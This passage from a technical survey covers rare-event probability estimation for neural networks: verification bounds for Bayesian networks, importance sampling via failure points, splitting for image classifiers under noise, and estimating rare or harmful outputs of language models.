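The simplest way to do step 2 is interval propagation, which computes the smallest and largest possible value of every product and sum. The resulting bounds can be loose. Suppose a unit's output $z$ lies between 1 and 2, and the next layer computes $w_1 z + w_2 z$ with $w_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $w_2$ between $-1.1$ and $-0.9$. The true range is from $-0.4$ to $0.4$, but interval propagation gives $-1.3$ to $1.3$ because it treats the two copies of $z$ as unrelated. Linear propagation bounds each layer by linear functions of its inputs, which keeps some of the dependence between such terms. In Wicker and colleagues'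 tests, it gave slightly better bounds but took about five times as long.

Their published lower bounds on the probability of safety are too high because of an error in the code, which Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) found in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The published bounds ranged from 0.970 to 0.9999 for a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 posterior draws. For each weight, the code added up the probability of all the ranges that appear in any safe box, and only then multiplied over the weights. This counts combinations of ranges from different boxes that nobody has checked. Suppose one safe box contains the networks whose weights are all below their medians, and another contains those whose weights are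 all above. With 100 weights, the two boxes together have probability $2^{-99}$, but the code would return 1.

Batten and colleagues corrected the code and improved the search. Their method enlarges each box in steps until the safety check fails. A second version extends the box further in directions where the gradient indicates that the output stays safe. The table gives each method's average lower bound on the probability of safety for handwritten digits, with the same number of propagation runs for each. The numbers of weights are calculated from the layer sizes.

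| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Input change $\epsilon$ | Fixed boxes | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 101,770 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,050 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 50 | 42,310 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 256 | 269,322 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 669,706 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
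| 2 × 1,024 | 1,863,690 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The bounds get worse with width, but the wider two-layer networks were also less accurate, so width may not be the only cause. For most networks, the bounds were below estimates from 50 posterior draws. The averages don't show how much the bounds differed between images. With one layer of 256 units, 89% of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9% or below 0.1%. An image in the upper group has a certified $p$ below $10^{-3}$, which is useful but much weaker than a guarantee of $10^{-6}$.

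Bounds this high are possible with so many weights only because most of these posteriors are extremely narrow, with standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$. In general, the probability of a box shrinks exponentially with the number of weights. A box reaching three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of the probability for each weight, but only 7% of the joint probability for 1,000 weights. Adding more boxes of the same size doesn't help much, because exponentially many would be needed.

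Larger boxes can also give loose bounds. Let the output be $f = (w_1 + \dots + w_n)/\sqrt{n}$ with $n = 1{,}000$ independent standard normal weights, so that $f$ is itself standard normal. To certify $p \leq 10^{-6}$ with one box, the box must extend 6.1 standard deviations in both directions for every weight. Its worst corner has $f = 6.1\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 193$, so the certificate only works for limits above 193, although the true probability is $10^{-6}$ at a limit of 4.75. Extending the box to infinity in the safe direction lowers this limit only to 190. The output range is exact in this example, so the whole gap comes from the shape of the box, which includes networks whose weights are all extreme in the same direction.

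Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, added upper bounds on the probability of safety by collecting boxes of weights that are provably unsafe. They tested an aircraft collision-avoidance system of 40 Bayesian networks, each with 125 hidden units, and divided its inputs into 1.8 million regions. They reported a probability of safety above 0.98 for 74% of the regions and below 0.05 for 21%, with 6% undecided.

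These percentages are hard to reconcile with the method as described, which used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of every weight's sampled value. That range contains at most 98.8% of a weight's probability, so with 1,000 independent weights, five boxes together hold less than 0.01% of the posterior. According to the paper, these networks have about 5,000 weights, so the boxes would hold even less. It seems unwise to treat the figures as certified until someone explains the discrepancy.

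When the posterior is a set of samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the method shrinks each box to a single point and counts the samples it can prove safe. The resulting bound is certain for the sampled networks, but the rule of three limits how strong it can be for the full posterior.

### What a learned proposal would add

In the linear example, a proposal shifted to the most likely failure point estimates $p = 10^{-6}$ to within 10% using about 540 draws. A learned proposal could bring the same kind of relative accuracy to a Bayesian classifier. The fitting algorithms need a score that rises towards the event, and a natural choice is the largest margin by which any wrong class beats the right one,

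$$s(\theta) = \max_{x \in T}\Bigl[\max_{c \neq c^*} f_c(x,\theta) - f_{c^*}(x,\theta)\Bigr],$$

where $c^*$ is the right class. A network is unsafe when $s(\theta) \geq 0$. Computing $s$ exactly is as hard as verification, but an attack gives a lower bound on it and interval or linear propagation gives an upper bound. One could fit the proposal with the cheap attack and apply both checks to the final draws. The weighted share of draws on which the attack succeeds then estimates a lower bound on $p$, and the weighted share that propagation cannot prove safe estimates an upper bound.

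With a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the importance weights are easy to compute. If the fitted proposal had a chi-square divergence of 10, a relative error of 10% would take 1,000 draws, or about seven minutes at 0.4 seconds each, plus fitting time. Plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million draws and more than a year for the same error.

This approach might suit the very narrow posteriors in the table. When the weights hardly vary, the output at each input is nearly linear in the weights, so the unsafe set is close to a union of half-spaces, one for each pair of an input in $T$ and a wrong class. A few shifted normals might cover this set, but a proposal aimed at one input or class could miss the others.

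The main drawback of using a learned proposal instead would be losing the certified bound. If the search for boxes misses some safe weights, the bound on $p$ is too high, which errs on the side of caution, but a learned proposal that misses some unsafe weights usually gives an estimate that is too low.

However, the two approaches can be combined. Suppose certified boxes cover all but a share $u$ of the posterior. Draws that land in a box need no check, so plain Monte Carlo reaches relative error $\varepsilon$ with about $u/(p\varepsilon^2)$ checks. For an image with a certified bound of 99.9%, estimating $p = 10^{-6}$ to within 10% would take 100,000 checks instead of 100 million, and the upper bound of $10^{-3}$ would still hold with certainty. Sampling mainly from the uncovered part with a learned proposal could reduce the number further.

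No published study appears to have fitted a proposal to the unsafe weights of a Bayesian classifier. Recent probabilistic verifiers such as *BaB-prob* (2025) fix the weights and let the inputs vary, while Tyagi and colleagues fitted proposals for material properties.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) fits mixtures of normals that have a full covariance in only a few directions and a single shared variance in all the others. With ten such directions, each normal for the 22,308-weight strain-field network would need about 250,000 numbers, a thousandth of what a full covariance matrix takes. To use such a mixture for a network's weights, one would first have to rescale each weight by its posterior standard deviation. Even then, the shared variance would have to be accurate to within about 1%, because a 1% error in all 22,308 directions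 triples the average squared importance weight.

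## Fixed networks with random inputs: most likely failure points and learned event sets

When the weights are fixed and only the input is random, the dimension can be much smaller. The strain-field network of Cho and colleagues has 22,308 weights but only 12 inputs. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear in the input, so an optimiser can find the most likely failure point and prove that no other is more likely. Weights in successive layers multiply one another, so the networks are not piecewise linear in the weights, and the same search works for a Bayesian network only if a single layer is random.

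### Searching a ReLU network for failure points

Bai, Huang and colleagues search for the failure points of the event $g(X) \geq \gamma$, where $g$ is a trained network and $X$ is Gaussian. After the inputs are rescaled to independent standard normals, the most likely failure point is again the one closest to the origin.

To make this a problem that standard solvers accept, each ReLU unit gets a switch $z$ that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input $v$ lies between known limits $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, its output $y = \max(v, 0)$ satisfies

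$$y \geq v, \qquad y \geq 0, \qquad y \leq v - l(1-z), \qquad y \leq uz.$$

With $z = 1$ these inequalities force $y = v$, and with $z = 0$ they force $y = 0$. Everything except the switches is linear, so the search is a mixed-integer optimisation problem. The solver tries settings of the switches and discards a whole group of settings when a bound shows that the group cannot contain a closer point. In the worst case, the solving time grows exponentially with the number of units. Max-pooling layers and random forests have similar formulations.

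If the event is convex, one failure point is enough, because the whole event lies in the half-space beyond the hyperplane through that point. Otherwise, the search continues for more failure points.

1. Find the point $a_1$ of the event closest to the origin.
2. Cut off the half-space $a_1 \cdot (x - a_1) \geq 0$, which a normal distribution centred on $a_1$ covers.
3. Find the closest point of whatever remains of the event, and cut off its half-space too.
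4. Repeat until nothing remains. This gives $r$ points $a_1, \dots, a_r$, in order of increasing distance.
5. Draw from an equal mixture of $r$ normal distributions with means $a_i$ and the original covariance.

The importance weight of a draw $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{r}{\sum_{i=1}^{r} \exp\left(a_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}|a_i|^2\right)}.$$

### The efficiency theorem

Every point $x$ of the event lies in at least one of the half-spaces, so $a_i \cdot x \geq |a_i|^2$ for some $i$. That term of the sum is then at least $e^{|a_i|^2/2}$, and the weight is at most $r\,e^{-|a_i|^2/2}$. Since $a_1$ is the closest point, no weight in the event exceeds $r\,e^{-\lambda/2}$ with $\lambda = |a_1|^2$, and therefore

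$$1 + \chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q) \leq \frac{r\,e^{-\lambda/2}}{p}.$$

For $Z > 4$ the right-hand side is 10.6, while the true value is 5.5.

Bai and colleagues use this bound to prove that the estimator is logarithmically efficient as $\gamma$ grows. The network must be piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, and $g(X) \geq \gamma$ must have positive probability for every $\gamma$, which rules out networks with a bounded output. Under these conditions, $p$ falls like $e^{-\lambda/2}$ up to a factor polynomial in $\gamma$, so the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially in $\gamma$.

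The theorem keeps the network and the input dimension fixed. For a smooth boundary, the second-order formula from the earlier section gives a bound of about $r\sqrt{2\pi\lambda \det H}$, which grows with the number of failure points and with the curvature in every direction along the boundary. Both can be large when there are many inputs. The outside of a sphere is an extreme case, since every point on the sphere's surface is a failure point and the loop would never end.

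### Experiments

The main test uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. The event is roughly convex, and its failure point, $(3.37, 2.61)$, is 4.26 from the origin. A convex event lies within a half-space at the same distance from the origin, so $p$ is at most about $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ for inputs of variance 1 and $4 \times 10^{-15}$ for variance 0.3.

As a baseline for the failure-point proposal, Bai and colleagues draw points uniformly from a box that contains the event and weight them, which is reasonable with two inputs but impractical with many. They report that as the input variance decreases, the relative error of a single draw rises from about 2.5 to 10 for the proposal and from 5 to 55 for uniform sampling. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes between 625 and 10,000 draws with the proposal, and between 2,500 and 300,000 with uniform sampling.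 They did not run plain Monte Carlo, but by the formula for its relative error, it would need at least ten million draws at variance 1 and more than $10^{16}$ at variance 0.3.

*Designing Importance Samplers to Simulate Machine Learning Predictors via Optimization* (Huang, Lam and Zhao, 2018) presented an earlier version of the method, which matched the accuracy of 50,000 uniform draws with about 12,000 importance-sampling draws. This agrees with the fourfold saving at variance 1.

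Finding the first failure point took 0.2 to 0.44 seconds for networks with 150 to 200 hidden units, and the time did not clearly increase with network size. This is encouraging, but the range of sizes is narrow and these networks had only two inputs.

A more realistic test uses a network that classifies gamma-ray telescope signals from 10 features. The network has two hidden layers with 20 units and is 87% accurate. The event is that Gaussian noise on the features of one correctly classified example changes the network's answer. Even for this small network, the loop found 217 failure points, compared with 53 for a random forest trained on the same data. With 50,000 draws per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow at all noise levels. This test has no baseline, but because the search is exhaustive, the narrow intervals are more trustworthy than they would be for a fitted proposal.

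### Leaving out a failure point

Finding all the failure points can take much longer than the sampling. An estimate can leave out a failure point if little of the event's probability lies near it. Bai and colleagues also tested an event with two separate regions, whose failure points are 4.16 and 5.51 from the origin. With inputs of variance 1, the farther region holds only about 0.1% of the event's probability, so an estimate without it would be nearly right.

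The table gives the calculated number of draws needed for 10% relative error as the lower threshold of the earlier two-sided event $|Z| > 4$ varies. The proposal is either the normal with mean 4 or an equal mixture of that normal and a component centred on the lower threshold.

| Second region | Typical estimate with mean 4 only, as a share of $p$ | Draws by the variance formula, mean 4 only | Draws, both means |
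|---|---|---|---|
| $Z < -3.6$ | 17% | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 630 |
| $Z < -4$ | 50% | $10^{17}$ | 450 |
| $Z < -5$ | 99.1% | $10^{17}$ | 980 |
| $Z < -6$ | 99.997% | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 1,000 |

In the first row, the omitted region is the more likely one, and the estimate is about a sixth of the true value. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that this kind of error can go undetected when the event is $Z \geq \gamma$ or $Z \leq -k\gamma$ with $0 < k < 3$. The true relative variance of the one-sided proposal grows exponentially in $\gamma$, but if the number of draws grows only polynomially, the estimate settles on $P(Z \geq \gamma)$ and the relative error computed from the sample stays small.

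In the last row, by contrast, the variance formula gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ draws because of a region that holds 0.003% of the probability, although 450 draws would nearly always give an answer within about 10 or 20% of the truth. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that variance is the wrong criterion in such cases. They propose requiring only that the estimate be close to $p$ with high probability, for a number of draws that does not grow exponentially. Under standard large-deviation conditions, a proposal that covers only the most likely failure points meets this requirement.

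They present the criterion as a complement to the variance, because it is safe only if the omitted points are less likely. The search loop can help check this, since it finds the points in order of distance from the origin. The rest of the event is at least as far out as the next point, so its probability is at most that of a standard normal draw landing at least that far from the origin. In the two-region test this bound is $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, under 2% of the total probability, so one could stop after the first point. With ten inputs, the same distance would give a bound of $7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is too far above $p$ to be useful.

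Unequal mixture weights also avoid the choice. In the last row of the table, giving the second component 1% of the draws instead of half reduces the number needed from 1,000 to about 460, and no importance weight can become very large. Bai and colleagues mention such tuning but use equal mixture weights throughout. With 217 failure points, equal weights could require considerably more draws.

### Learning an unknown event set

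So far the network itself has defined the event. Often the network only stands in for a slower system, and then its errors matter too. The two-input network above was trained on 2,601 values of a known function, so we can measure its errors. At the network's failure point, where its output is 500, the function's value is 501.2. The network is off by a quarter of a percent there, and its errors put its failure point 4.26 from the origin instead of 4.15. The factor $e^{-\lambda/2}$ is then about 1.5 times too small for inputs of variance 1 and four times too small for variance 0.3, and more draws from the proposal would not reveal this.

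Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE for systems that one can simulate but not analyse. It learns a set that contains the whole event and estimates that set's probability, which is an upper bound on $p$.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Suppose the event occurs only where all inputs are positive. The assumption is then that if an input $x$ causes the event, so does every input at least as large as $x$ in all coordinates. For example, when one car follows another, harder braking by the car in front should never turn a crash into a safe outcome. If a simulated input does not cause a crash, then neither does any input in the box of those that are no larger in any coordinate. The event therefore cannot occur anywhere in the union of these boxes.

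1. Simulate the system on a first set of inputs, and label each one as a hit or a miss. The inputs can come from any method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Form the union of the boxes that the misses prove safe.
3. Train a ReLU network $\hat g$ to separate hits from misses.
4. Lower the classifier's threshold $\kappa$ until every input with $\hat g(x) < \kappa$ lies inside the safe union. The set $\hat g(x) \geq \kappa$ then contains the event.
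5. Find the failure points of this set with the search loop, and estimate its probability from the mixture.

Step 4 is another mixed-integer problem. The last step requires no simulations, because the classifier decides which draws count.

A simpler version, which Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner, skips the classifier and uses everything outside the boxes. That set has a jagged boundary with many corners, each of which can add a failure point. In a two-dimensional example, the lazy learner had 64 failure points, compared with two for the classifier's smoother boundary.

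### What the certificate guarantees

An ordinary efficiency certificate requires $P(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon p) \leq \delta$, with a number of draws that grows at most polynomially in $\ln(1/p)$. Arief and colleagues relax it to

$$P(\hat p < (1-\varepsilon)\,p) \leq \delta,$$

so the estimate may be too high by any amount but only rarely too low. They prove that Deep-PrAE satisfies this with a fixed number of first-stage simulations, if the event is monotone and the learned set meets the conditions of their efficiency theorem.

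The relaxed certificate protects only against underestimates, so a method that always returned 1 would satisfy it. The bound is more useful the more closely the learned set fits the event. A separate theorem limits the share of safe inputs that the learned set includes by mistake. One of its terms shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of simulations and $d$ is the number of input variables. With 15 input variables, halving this term takes about 33,000 times as many simulations.

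Proving inputs safe gets harder as the dimension grows, because a miss proves an input safe only if the miss is at least as large in every coordinate. For an input at the median of all 15 coordinates, a random draw meets this condition with probability $2^{-15}$, or about one in 33,000. Ten thousand draws from the original distribution would therefore often fail to prove even this ordinary input safe. Simulating more extreme inputs helps, which is one reason to use cross-entropy in the first stage.

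Arief and colleagues also tested a modified version that simulates the system on the final draws and counts only those that fall in the event. Its estimate is unbiased, and the earlier bound on the weights still holds because the half-spaces cover the learned set and therefore the event. If $\bar\lambda$ is the squared distance to the closest point of the learned set, then $1 + \chi^2$ is at most $r\,e^{-\bar\lambda/2}/p$. A loose outer set then requires more draws instead of raising the estimate. This version seems the better choice for a user who can run the extra simulations.

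### The driving test

In the driving test, a car controlled by a standard car-following model drives behind a car that changes its throttle randomly every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 Gaussian inputs. The event is a crash, and the following car can brake at up to $2\gamma$ metres per second squared, where $\gamma$ is a parameter.

Arief and colleagues used 10,000 samples for each method. Plain Monte Carlo did not sample the rare event at any setting. With $\gamma = 1$, Deep-PrAE found 42 failure points and the lazy learner found 5,644. Multilevel splitting and cross-entropy with a single normal gave stable estimates, but these were lower than those from the modified Deep-PrAE and a 64-component cross-entropy mixture. Since all these methods tend to underestimate, the lower estimates are probably wrong.

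The method also produces a lower bound from a learned set that lies inside the event. Arief and colleagues report a tightness of $10^{-2}$ for Deep-PrAE and $10^{-6}$ for the lazy learner. This appears to be the ratio of the lower bound to the upper, so the Deep-PrAE bounds would be about a factor of 100 apart. They also report that 1,000 simulations, taking about 400 seconds in total, give a relative error of around 1%, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. But that error is for the probability of the learned set used for the upper bound, and that probability may be many times $p$.

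Deep-PrAE's tighter bounds are surprising. If both methods use the same misses, its outer set contains the lazy learner's outer set by construction, so its upper bound should be at least as high. The difference could come from the large sampling errors in the lazy learner's estimates, or from dropping some of the misses, which Arief and colleagues note can be done to speed up the search. It would be more worrying if the classifier's threshold did not fully satisfy step 4, because the upper bound would then lose its guarantee.

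The evidence for monotonicity is also limited. Arief and colleagues checked it by plotting crashes for pairs of inputs among the first five, with the other inputs held constant. The plots cover 10 of the 105 possible pairs, and such plots cannot rule out exceptions elsewhere.

In simpler examples, the bounds were closer to the true probability. For a ten-step random walk crossing a threshold, the upper bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability. In a two-dimensional example with $p = 4.1 \times 10^{-24}$, the bounds always contained the true value. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, despite a reported relative error below 5%, and splitting gave estimates 30 to 40% too low. The modified Deep-PrAE was accurate even though its first-stage samples came from the same faulty cross-entropy run.

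When the event is the outside of a five-dimensional ball, the true set has infinitely many failure points. A classifier with 10 hidden units gave 49 failure points, while one with 20 units gave 153 and a tighter bound. A wider classifier can therefore fit the event more closely, but it requires a longer search and more mixture components.

*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a follow-up on autonomous vehicles, presents Deep IS, which uses a neural network to build the proposal and estimates the failure rate itself rather than only an upper bound. The paper reports that Deep IS needs 43 times fewer samples than the naive method, a much smaller saving than in the two-input examples. Deep IS also lacks Deep-PrAE's protection against underestimation.

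### Image classifiers under random noise

An image classifier has far more inputs than any of these examples. Let $x^*$ be a correctly classified image and $x^* + \sigma Z$ the same image with independent Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The event is that the classifier mislabels the noisy image. A 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit has 784 random inputs, and a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072.

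The simplest guarantee comes from plain sampling. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) proves that if all of

$$N \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right)$$

random inputs keep the right class, the probability of misclassification is at most $\epsilon$, with confidence $1 - \delta$. At 95% confidence this takes about $8/\epsilon$ model calls, somewhat more than the $3/\epsilon$ of the rule of three. A bound of one in a million would therefore require eight million calls for each image.

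Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, reaches small probabilities with fewer network calls and without importance weights. Bai and colleagues note that Webb and colleagues introduced its use for measuring neural network robustness. The method needs a score $s$ that increases as inputs get closer to the event, such as the network's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the correct class.

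1. Draw $N$ noise vectors and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that the top tenth exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Refill the population by copying the survivors, and move each copy at random. For Gaussian noise $z$, a suitable move is $z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta\xi$, with $\xi$ a fresh standard normal vector and $\beta$ a step size. Reject the move if the score falls below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the classifier starts to be wrong.
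5. Multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

For $p = 10^{-6}$ there are six levels. If the moves were good enough to make the copies independent, the relative variance of the product would be $54/N$, so a relative error of 10% would take $N = 5{,}400$. With ten moves per copy, that is about 275,000 model calls, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo. At $p = 10^{-12}$, the same accuracy would take 1.2 million calls instead of $10^{14}$. The number of calls grows like the square of $\ln(1/p)$.

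The move in step 3 leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged in any dimension, so there are no weights that could degenerate as the number of pixels grows. But in high dimensions, most moves may be rejected or very short. The copies then stay close together, and the estimate is less accurate than the formula suggests. According to Arief and colleagues, nobody has proved that splitting is efficient with these dependent moves. The whole population can also end up in one region and miss another, as in their two-dimensional example.

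Often the exact probability matters less than whether it is below some limit. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) turn splitting into a hypothesis test that classifies a network as locally robust if the estimated failure probability is below a critical level. They prove guarantees for finite sample sizes and report testing large networks with few model calls.

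An idealised version of splitting, which replaces only the lowest-scoring point at each step, shows why a test can need few model calls. With $N$ points, the number of replacements before the population reaches the event has a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. For $N = 100$ and a critical level of $10^{-6}$, the mean is about 1,400 replacements, or 14,000 model calls at ten moves per replacement. The relative error is 37%, which is too large for a good estimate but small enough to recognise a network whose failure probability is a tenth of the critical level.

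### Using gradients and misclassified inputs

Splitting treats the classifier as a black box, so it does not use the network's gradients, which are easy to compute. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses these gradients to estimate the failure probability. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) returns to importance sampling and uses a misclassified input near $x^*$ to guide the proposal.

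In its simplest form, such an estimator centres a normal distribution on the misclassified input. If that input is $x^* + \sigma a$, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(z_i)\,\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2 - a \cdot z_i\right), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(a, I).$$

Each draw takes one model call, in addition to the calls used to find $a$. If the boundary is flat and $a$ is its closest point to the origin, the event's probability is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $|a|$, which the first-order reliability method computes without sampling. Sampling corrects this value when the boundary is curved.

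The accuracy depends heavily on how close $a$ is to the most likely failure point. The table gives the calculated number of model calls needed for 10% relative error at $p = 10^{-6}$, excluding the search. The boundary is flat, and $a$ lies on it at various distances from the closest point, measured in standard deviations of the noise on one pixel.

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100 million |
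| Multilevel splitting, independent copies, ten moves each | 275,000 |
| Shifted normal, at the closest point | 540 |
| Shifted normal, 2 standard deviations away | 35,000 |
| Shifted normal, 3 standard deviations away | 5.2 million |

The shifted normal is worse than plain Monte Carlo beyond about 3.5 standard deviations. Staying within that limit is demanding, because the noise vector on a 32-by-32 colour image has a typical length of 55 standard deviations. Tit and Furon acknowledge that their method depends on how well it searches for misclassified inputs.

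They compared the method with first- and second-order reliability methods and with cross-entropy importance sampling, using MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour images. Its estimates were accurate for a variety of models, but it could not handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

Curvature may be part of the reason. By the formula for a shifted normal, each direction along the boundary multiplies the number of draws by $h/\sqrt{2h-1}$, where $h$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $H$. If $h = 1.01$ in every direction, the boundary is almost flat, and the total factor is only 1.04 for MNIST and 1.16 for CIFAR-10, but about 1,600 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 inputs. At $h = 1.1$ the factors are 26, 340,000 and $10^{271}$. The boundaries of real classifiers probably curve strongly in a few directions and very little in most. If so, adjusting the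 proposal only in those few directions might extend the method to larger images.

Some recent work on random input noise measures average error instead of rare failures. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on a network's mean squared error for a given amount of noise. It is quick to compute and treats the network as a black box. By Markov's inequality, a bound on the mean squared error also limits the probability of a large error, but only weakly. It limits that probability to one in a million only for errors at least a thousand times the root-mean-square bound.

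## Language models: rare tokens, harmful replies and near-perfect benchmarks

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so its random input is discrete. There is no Gaussian noise to shift and no closest failure point to look for. The importance weight is the probability of a text under the original distribution divided by its probability under the proposal.

Four studies estimate the probabilities of rare events in language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small model outputs a particular token when prompts are drawn at random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses the same problem with a new estimator and a new way of scoring. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal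 and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a random reply to a fixed prompt is harmful. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies school mathematics questions with random names and numbers.

| Study | What is random | Proposal | Reference value | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The prompt | Prompts that favour the target token | 4.3 billion plain draws | Not reported at equal accuracy |
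| Parulekar and Liu | The prompt | None (splitting) | 4.3 billion plain draws | Not reported at equal accuracy |
| Angell and colleagues | The reply | A version of the model that produces harmful replies more often | 10,000 plain replies per query | 10 to 20 times |
| Kim and colleagues | The question and the answers | Cross-entropy fit, mixed with the original distribution | 1 billion draws from stored answers | 1 to 156 times |

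### Searching for prompts

Wu and Hilton built prompts of 21 to 34 tokens by drawing each token independently from one of eight sources, such as English words, Python code or hexadecimal characters. Their models have one, two or four layers, 512 numbers in each internal state and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each model outputs the highest-scoring token in its vocabulary, so only the prompt is random. For most combinations of model and source, they picked 256 output tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator had about 65,536 model calls per token, with which plain Monte Carlo would average less than one hit.

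Their first importance sampler, ITGIS, changes the probability of each prompt token separately. If $p_i(x_i)$ is the original probability of token $x_i$ at position $i$, the proposal is

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{g_i(x_i)/T},$$

where $g_i(x_i)$ estimates how much that token raises the target's score. The algorithm gets $g_i$ from the gradient of the score, averaged over draws from the current proposal, and updates it in 256 rounds of 256 draws. A lower temperature $T$ moves the proposal further from the original distribution.

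A proposal that samples each token independently can't capture dependence between tokens. Suppose a model outputs the target whenever the last two tokens are equal, and each is one of 1,000 equally likely tokens. A proposal that favours the same token in both positions covers a thousandth of the event, while one that favours no token is no better than plain Monte Carlo.

The second sampler, MHIS, uses the target's score $s(x)$ for the whole prompt, with $q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}$. A random walk samples from this distribution by changing one token at a time, and gradients suggest the replacements. Since the normalising constant is unknown, Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same draws, and the result simplifies to

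$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_j \mathbf{1}_A(x_j)\,e^{-s(x_j)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s(x_j)/T}}.$$

This is the self-normalised estimator again, so the walk must also visit prompts that miss the event.

### Extrapolating from activations

Both samplers have to find prompts that produce the target, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hash as random would give the right probability.

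The other two methods run the model on ordinary random prompts and extrapolate. The simpler one assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score is normally distributed, and estimates the chance that the gap reaches zero.

The other, QLD, uses the 512 final activations from which the model computes its scores. It applies a linear change of variables that makes these numbers uncorrelated with variance 1, then finds the shortest activation vector that produces the target, which would be the most likely failure point if the activations were Gaussian. QLD then splits each sampled activation into a part $a$ along this vector and a remainder $b$, and pairs every $a$ with every $b$ as if they were independent, which turns the 65,536 draws into 4.3 billion artificial ones. For each $b$, the values of $a$ that produce the target form an interval, so the algorithm can count the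 hits by sorting instead of checking every pair.

To see why pairing helps, suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal numbers and the event is $a + b > 8$, which has probability $7.7 \times 10^{-9}$. Among 65,536 draws, about two have $a > 4$ and about two have $b > 4$, so a few pairs are likely to satisfy $a + b > 8$. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 130 million draws for one expected hit. Pairing would not help if the event depended on $a$ alone.

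The independence assumption also introduces an error that more draws can't remove. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more draws, its accuracy improved at first but levelled off below that of the importance samplers.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

A squared error would be nearly useless for comparing these methods, because the most likely tokens would dominate it. An estimate of $10^{-7}$ for a true probability of $10^{-9}$ is a hundred times too high but has a squared error of only about $10^{-14}$. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss instead, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability $p$ to the estimate $\hat p$:

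$$D(p,\hat p) = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so someone who is unsure of $p$ minimises the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about $p$.

The importance samplers often return an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replace each estimate by $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$ and choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss on the other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight sources after this correction. The first row gives the loss of the best constant estimate, which they treat as the performance of plain Monte Carlo.

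| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS (independent tokens) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS (random walk) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

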